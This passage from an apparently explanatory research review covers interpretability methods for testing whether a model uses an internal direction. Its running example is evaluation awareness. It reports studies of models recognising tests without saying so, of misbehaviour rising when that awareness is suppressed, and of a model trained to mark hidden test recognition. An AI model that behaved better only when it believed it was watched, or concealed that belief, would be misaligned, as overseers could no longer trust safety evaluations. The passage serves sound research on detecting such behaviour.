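For Olmo3-32B, which showed awareness most often, p was 0.061 and the maximum possible correlation is about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, p was 0.0017 and the maximum is about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, random directions reached higher correlations than the probe, so Heidari and colleagues could learn very little from the probe about which prompts would make a model mention a test.

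Steering made models mention tests more. On the four models where Heidari and colleagues tried it, the average rating rose by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, while Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and many empty responses. The added vectors were large, up to the length of an average activation. The results show that the direction can make a model talk about being in a test, but not that the model normally uses the direction or that steering would change its behavior in other ways.

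The direction also may not be specific to tests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B to include type hints, optional labels in Python code, whenever it suspected a test. Half of the prompts imitated how AI researchers write, and half imitated how ordinary users write. They measured evaluation awareness by how well the type hints distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Steering with SAE features linked to scheming, such as concern about getting caught, improved this score. Features linked to sycophancy, such as concern about ratings, improved it by a similar amount.

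Baek and colleagues argue that a model which behaves differently under observation may be trying to please researchers rather than hiding its own goals. The steering result is compatible with that, but it could also arise because neither group of features isolates its concept. The team chose each group using only five prompts, and a researcher's writing style is only a rough sign that the model is being tested.

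### A model trained to reveal unspoken awareness

A model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute that illustrate this. When questioned after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

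To get examples with known labels, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified the conversation as a test, but not to discuss the test in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol 5.0% of the time. The rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt stated that it wasn't.

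They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, reached 0.717. Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. Some of the apparent successes came from the wording of the prompts. On one benchmark, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

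One direction was effective for steering but useless as a probe, with a median AUROC of 0.485 just before the model began its reasoning. The table shows how often the model used the symbol when Donnelly and colleagues steered along that direction.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards "evaluation" | Steered towards "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Real user conversations | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

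Luikham's deception experiments showed a similar mismatch between probing and steering. The comparison isn't exact here, because steering changed six layers while the probe read a single activation. The symbol also seems to track exam-like questions more than recognition of safety tests. It appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but slightly less often on those where it had said the request might be meant to test it (−0.09).

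### Does awareness change how models behave?

For safety, it matters more whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, sometimes adding that the situation was real and sometimes that a grader would assess the response. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the models were told the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told about the grader. Both statements lowered compliance although only the second suggests a test, so the models may have been responding to a reminder that their answer mattered.

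In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues steered several layers at once with an evaluation-awareness direction and changed the results on three tasks, while random directions did not. This is evidence that the direction can influence more than what a model says about tests. Across their experiments, however, only 1 of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant, so a model that is good at detecting tests does not necessarily change its behaviour when it detects them.

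According to Baek and colleagues, Anthropic suppressed activations related to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misbehaviour increased. This is more relevant than an increase in remarks about tests, because the safety evaluation was meant to measure misbehaviour. But suppression could also weaken a model's restraint in general, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much less misbehaviour results from suppressing comparable but unrelated directions.

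Baek and colleagues report that when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, removed remarks showing awareness of the test from models' written reasoning, misbehaviour also increased. This shows that written reasoning can affect what a model does, but it doesn't identify any direction that the model uses. The effect may not be general. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on open reasoning models' answers.

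### Why refusal is easier to control

Refusal is part of a model's output, and a direction that controls it can act close to that output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the signal separating harmful from harmless requests in a multilingual model was strongest at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to that signal. Its length grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, although some of that growth would be expected because activations usually get longer with depth. Steering towards refusal therefore passes through little further computation, so its success shows that the model uses a refusal signal but reveals less about how the model identifies harmful requests.

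Evaluation awareness, unlike refusal, is not tied to a single behaviour. It can affect a safety test only by changing some other decision, such as whether to lie, help with a harmful request or deliberately fail. On many prompts there is no such decision to change. For example, the correct answer to a maths question is the same in a test and in ordinary use. Researchers can also see whether a model refused, but they cannot directly check whether it recognised a particular test.

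Even when a model uses its awareness of being tested, the effect on behaviour may be small. Suppose steering makes a model treat 60% of tests as ordinary use, and this leads to misbehaviour in a tenth of those cases. If the model misbehaves on 10% of prompts without steering and the extra cases don't overlap with these, the rate rises to 16%. With 100 prompts in each condition, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so an experiment would usually miss the increase. One hundred prompts were enough for Arditi and colleagues because removing the refusal direction changed most of the answers.

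## A set of tests for whether a safety concept is used

No study has settled whether models use their awareness of being tested, and the studies that come closest ran different tests on different models. Running a series of tests on one direction in one model would give stronger evidence. Neuroscientists and philosophers have published criteria for deciding when an internal state represents something, and most of these can be turned directly into experiments on a language model.

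### Four properties of a representation

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes four properties that neuroscientists look for. Its example is a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Here, s is the apple's ripeness, r is a brain response that might represent it, and n is another feature, such as colour. Entropy, H, measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. A vertical bar means "once we know".

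- Sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity is I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variation that ripeness accounts for.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). It equals 1 if colour makes no difference to the response among equally ripe apples.
- Functionality means that later processes get their information about ripeness from the response.

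Suppose half the apples are ripe and, independently, half are red, and the response takes a different value for each of the four combinations. Ripeness has 1 bit of entropy, the response has 2, and they share 1. Sensitivity is therefore 1, specificity is 0.5 and invariance to colour is 0. If the response's second bit came from random noise instead of colour, specificity would still be 0.5, but invariance would be 1.

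A probe's accuracy measures only sensitivity, which can mislead. If every red apple is ripe and every green one is unripe, a response to colour alone has perfect sensitivity to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity with colour held fixed, but that is impossible here because there are no unripe red apples. The experimenter needs a variety with both ripe and unripe apples of the same colour.

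Researchers can estimate the first three properties by observation. Functionality is causal, and Pohl and colleagues regard interventions as the best evidence for it.

### From a causal effect to a causal role

An intervention can show that a direction matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues treat these as separate questions in a set of principles for research on mechanisms. They say researchers should allow for the effects of their measurement choices and treat the object they study, such as a direction, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then establish whether the model uses the information, what job it does, how the parts that do it depend on one another, and what stays the same under other conditions. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to revise earlier answers, so the principles aren't meant as a fixed checklist.

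An experiment on mice shows why dependence between parts matters. Before a planned movement, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could apparently keep the plan and restore it to the other, so silencing only one would have made it look unimportant.

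### Standards for calling a state a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal state that resembles a belief, such as the belief a model might be said to hold that "this is a test". The state should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A state can meet each standard to different degrees, and no single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes for truth that were over 80% accurate on simple statements. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%.

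Harding adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. This requirement is useful because it predicts particular mistakes. For example, if an ordinary prompt happens to produce a high "test" score, the model should treat that prompt as a test.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. A person can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as a careful hunter treats every gun as loaded. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should follow the evidence. Researchers could therefore make a mistake more serious without changing the evidence that the model is in a test, and see whether the direction's score changes. The objection is a good reason not to say that a model "believes" it is in a test, but it is weaker against the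 claim that the model uses the information, because acceptance guides behaviour too.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI agent can finish a job faster by deleting files it has not backed up. It declines on 20% of ordinary prompts and 60% of prompts that look like tests. A linear probe on the layer 20 activations at the last prompt token separates the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.95. Let u be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. Does the model use u when it declines?

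The prompts should come in matched pairs. Heidari and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness direction from 16 pairs that shared a task and differed only in framing. Matching removes differences in topic but not in wording, so the next step is to train a classifier on the text alone. If that classifier reaches 0.94, the wording may explain nearly all of the probe's success, and Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing would show whether the activation adds anything beyond the text. The probe should also work when the prompts give the same evidence that the model is being tested in different words and formats.

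The choice of token can change a probe's result. In Nemotron3-49B, Heidari and colleagues' probe was near chance on the last token at every layer after the first few, so they also averaged its score over all the tokens of the prompt. Someone who checked only the last token at a middle layer would have concluded that the model lacked the information the probe was meant to detect.

Next, the researchers check whether the score predicts which prompts the model declines, both among test-like prompts and among ordinary ones. If it does, the direction is a better candidate for intervention, although something else could still cause both the score and the refusals.

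### Removing the direction and erasing the concept

The researchers can remove the direction without creating an unusual activation by setting each prompt's score along u to the average over all prompts. If the direction accounts for 25 points of the 40-point gap between ordinary and test-like prompts, and its effect simply adds to the effects of other signals, the gap should shrink to 15 points.

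They should then train a new probe on the altered activations. *Refit the Probe* recommends this based on an experiment with strings of matching brackets. Removing a probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still decode the concept as well as before. If the new probe still succeeds, they should next erase the concept.

Removing a direction may have no effect because the activations vary too little along it. *Refit the Probe* therefore interprets single-direction results only when the activations vary at least three times as much along the probe direction as along a random one. It also compares removing the probe direction with removing random directions along which the activations vary about equally. Removing these random directions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4% of its original value, so the amount of variation removed did not explain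 the damage from removing the probe directions.

Later layers could also restore the removed information. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy, guards against this by removing the same direction at every layer and token. Removing this much could easily damage something else, so the researchers would also need to check the agent's performance on unrelated tasks.

A statistically significant probe result does not reliably predict what removing the direction will do. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a direction for giving way to users in each of three models. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the lower score was well above what shuffled labels gave. Removing the direction whose probe scored 0.778 reduced how often the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage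 points. This suggests that better probes find more influential directions, but if only one of three models shows an effect, it will be the one with the best probe a third of the time by chance.

### Adding the direction at several doses

Researchers can base the doses on the data. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studies agents that ask for help too often, uses its training data to set two doses. One moves an example's score to the average of the other class, and the other overshoots that average by the full distance between the two class averages. If ordinary prompts average 2 along u and test-like ones average 6, these doses move an ordinary prompt to 6 and 10. Researchers could add a half dose, which moves the prompt to 4, and a push in the opposite direction. These would show whether the model declines steadily more often as the score rises.

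The same study applied its procedure to random directions, but this is a weak control because the two classes have almost the same average along a random direction, so the procedure barely moves the activation. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses 100 random directions with pushes of equal length, plus 10 directions from irrelevant word pairs. If u were no better than a random direction, it would have a larger effect than all 100 random directions less than 1% of the time.

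A failure to change behaviour is informative only if the push was strong enough. Jayabahu steered along the better truth direction with pushes of up to 8.6% of a typical activation's length and found no orderly change in the answers, although a much larger push did shift them. The number of layers steered can also matter. When Nayan and colleagues steered one layer in three models, their AUROC measure of behaviour changed by at most 0.017. They needed to steer several layers at once to get a clear effect.

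A test may also need to steer along more than one direction. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning, steering along a single direction changed at most 5% of one type of example, while steering along eight together changed 14 of 57 (24.6%). *Detection != Reliable Control* adds a simple check of how much the steered text differs from the unsteered text. If the two are nearly identical, the experiment has hardly tested the direction.

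### Patching between matched prompts

In patching, a matching prompt sets the size of the push. Let x be an ordinary prompt, x′ its test-like partner, and h(x) and h(x′) their activations at layer 20. To patch only the direction u, the researchers replace h(x) with

h(x) + u uᵀ(h(x′) − h(x))

The term uᵀ(h(x′) − h(x)) is the difference between the two prompts' scores along u. Multiplying it by u gives the shift to add to h(x). For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8), h(x) = (1, 2) and h(x′) = (4, 3), the scores are 2.2 and 4.8. The shift is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), and the patched activation is (2.56, 4.08). Its score is 4.8, the same as the test-like prompt's, and the part of the activation at right angles to u is unchanged.

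Suppose that patching raises the rate of declining on ordinary prompts from 20% to 45%. The direction then carries

(45 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 62.5%

of the difference between ordinary and test-like prompts. With 100 prompts in each condition, treated as independent, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 92%. With 400, it would run from about 48% to 77%.

The share also depends on the scale. The same three rates give 66% in log-odds, which are often more natural for a model's choices. The researchers should also patch the whole activation at the same token and layer. If this raises the rate only to 52%, the remaining 8 points must depend on other tokens, and the direction accounts for 25 of the 32 points available at this token, or 78%.

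### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

The shares of different directions need not add up to 100%, so we can't conclude that other directions carry the remaining 37.5%. If either of two directions is enough to make the model cautious, patching either one into ordinary prompts raises the rate from 20% to 60%, so each has a share of 100% and the shares add up to 200%. If the model needs both directions, patching only one has no effect, so the shares add up to zero even though the two together produce the whole effect.

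The share can also change when the researchers patch the other way, from ordinary prompts into test-like ones. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the discrepancy as an interaction between the patched part and the rest of the model. Suppose that the reverse patch lowers the rate only from 60% to 50%, a share of 25%. The interaction is

60 − 45 − 50 + 20 = −15 points

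which is exactly the difference between the reverse effect of 10 points and the forward effect of 25. A negative interaction suggests that other signals in test-like prompts can partly stand in for the direction. A positive one suggests that the direction needs their help.

These discrepancies can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on a task where it must work out who receives an object. Restoring one attention head's normal activation in a run on an altered prompt raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575 logits, but removing that activation from a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.294. They prove that the discrepancy vanishes if later layers respond linearly over the relevant range, and they find that it is usually small when the two prompts are very similar. This is another reason to use closely matched pairs, although they can hide components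 that respond only to larger changes.

Overlap can also push the total above 100%. On the same task, Makelov and colleagues patched two directions in the residual stream that had a cosine similarity of 0.78. One had 114% of the effect of patching the whole residual stream at that token, and the other had 90%. The two directions largely carry the same signal, so adding their shares counts it twice. Adding the effects of patching a signal at layer 10 and again at layer 20 would also count it twice. The same problem occurs outside language models. In *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders*, several correlated markers accounted for more than 100% of an effect when analysed one at a time. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), analysing them together brought the total down to about 94%.

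### Finding what reads the direction, and repeating the tests

If later components read u, changing it should alter what they do. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in GPT-2 Small most affects which of the two names three attention heads attend to. This was one of the two overlapping directions, and DAS found the other. About 91% of the DAS direction's length lay in the part of the residual stream that determines where those heads attend, compared with 50% for a random direction. The direction therefore has the specific role of shifting the heads' attention towards one name and away from the other.

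The patching experiment on the invented agent could give the same percentage whether u carries recognition of a test or general caution, so the researchers might compare what should happen in each case when they add u. If u carries recognition of a test, adding it should make the agent more cautious about deleting files and perhaps more careful to show its work. If u carries general caution, adding it should make the agent hesitate over risky actions even when the researchers convincingly tell it in the prompt that nobody is testing it, and should have little effect on harmless tasks.

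The researchers then repeat the tests on new prompts, with other risky actions, and at other layers. Layer 20 may not be the best place to look. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues' best probe for evaluation awareness was typically a little less than halfway through the network. If patching works at layer 12 but fails at layer 20, the model may already have used the information by then. If patching works only on several tokens together, the model may hold copies of the information that can replace one another, like the two halves of the mouse's motor area.

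### What an operator needs and what a scientist needs

A monitor's operator can stop before the causal tests if the only goal is to flag transcripts in which the agent may have recognised a test. The operator needs the causal tests before intervening on the direction, for example by suppressing it during a safety evaluation. If the suppression also weakened the agent's general caution, the evaluation would overstate how dangerous the agent is in ordinary use.

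A scientist who wants to explain why the agent declined needs more than an average effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correlations, the average effects of an intervention, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one does not establish the next. If the refusal rate rises from 20% to 45%, for example, 30% of the prompts could have switched to declining and 5% could have switched the other way, so the average doesn't explain any single refusal. The paper also argues that causal analysis helps to predict when a method that works now will work elsewhere, which would matter to an operator too.

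### The strongest claim that each pattern allows

The table assumes that each reported effect is larger than the effect of suitable controls.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is accurate, but a text classifier does as well | Decodable only | Whether the probe reads anything beyond the wording |
| The probe beats text classifiers and works on reworded prompts | The activation carries information that those classifiers miss | Whether the model uses it |
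| The score also predicts behaviour among prompts with the same label | The score is a useful predictor of behaviour | Whether a common cause explains the link |
| Adding the direction changes behaviour, but removing it does not | The direction can influence behaviour | Whether the model normally uses it and has a backup, or doesn't use it |
| Removing the direction changes behaviour, but adding it does not | The behaviour depends on something along the direction | Whether the direction needs other signals, or the removal did unrelated damage |
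| Removing the direction has no effect, but erasing the concept does | The behaviour depends on something that the erasure removed | Whether that was the concept or something removed with it |
| No intervention changes behaviour | No evidence of use at this layer and token | Whether the model uses another copy, or the interventions were too weak |
| Patching has a large effect in one direction and a small one in reverse | The direction carries much of the effect in some contexts | Which other signals replace it or work with it |
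| Patching both ways, removal and dose tests agree, the results recur on new data, and known components read the direction | The direction carries much of the effect on this behaviour | Whether its label is right, and whether it affects other behaviours |
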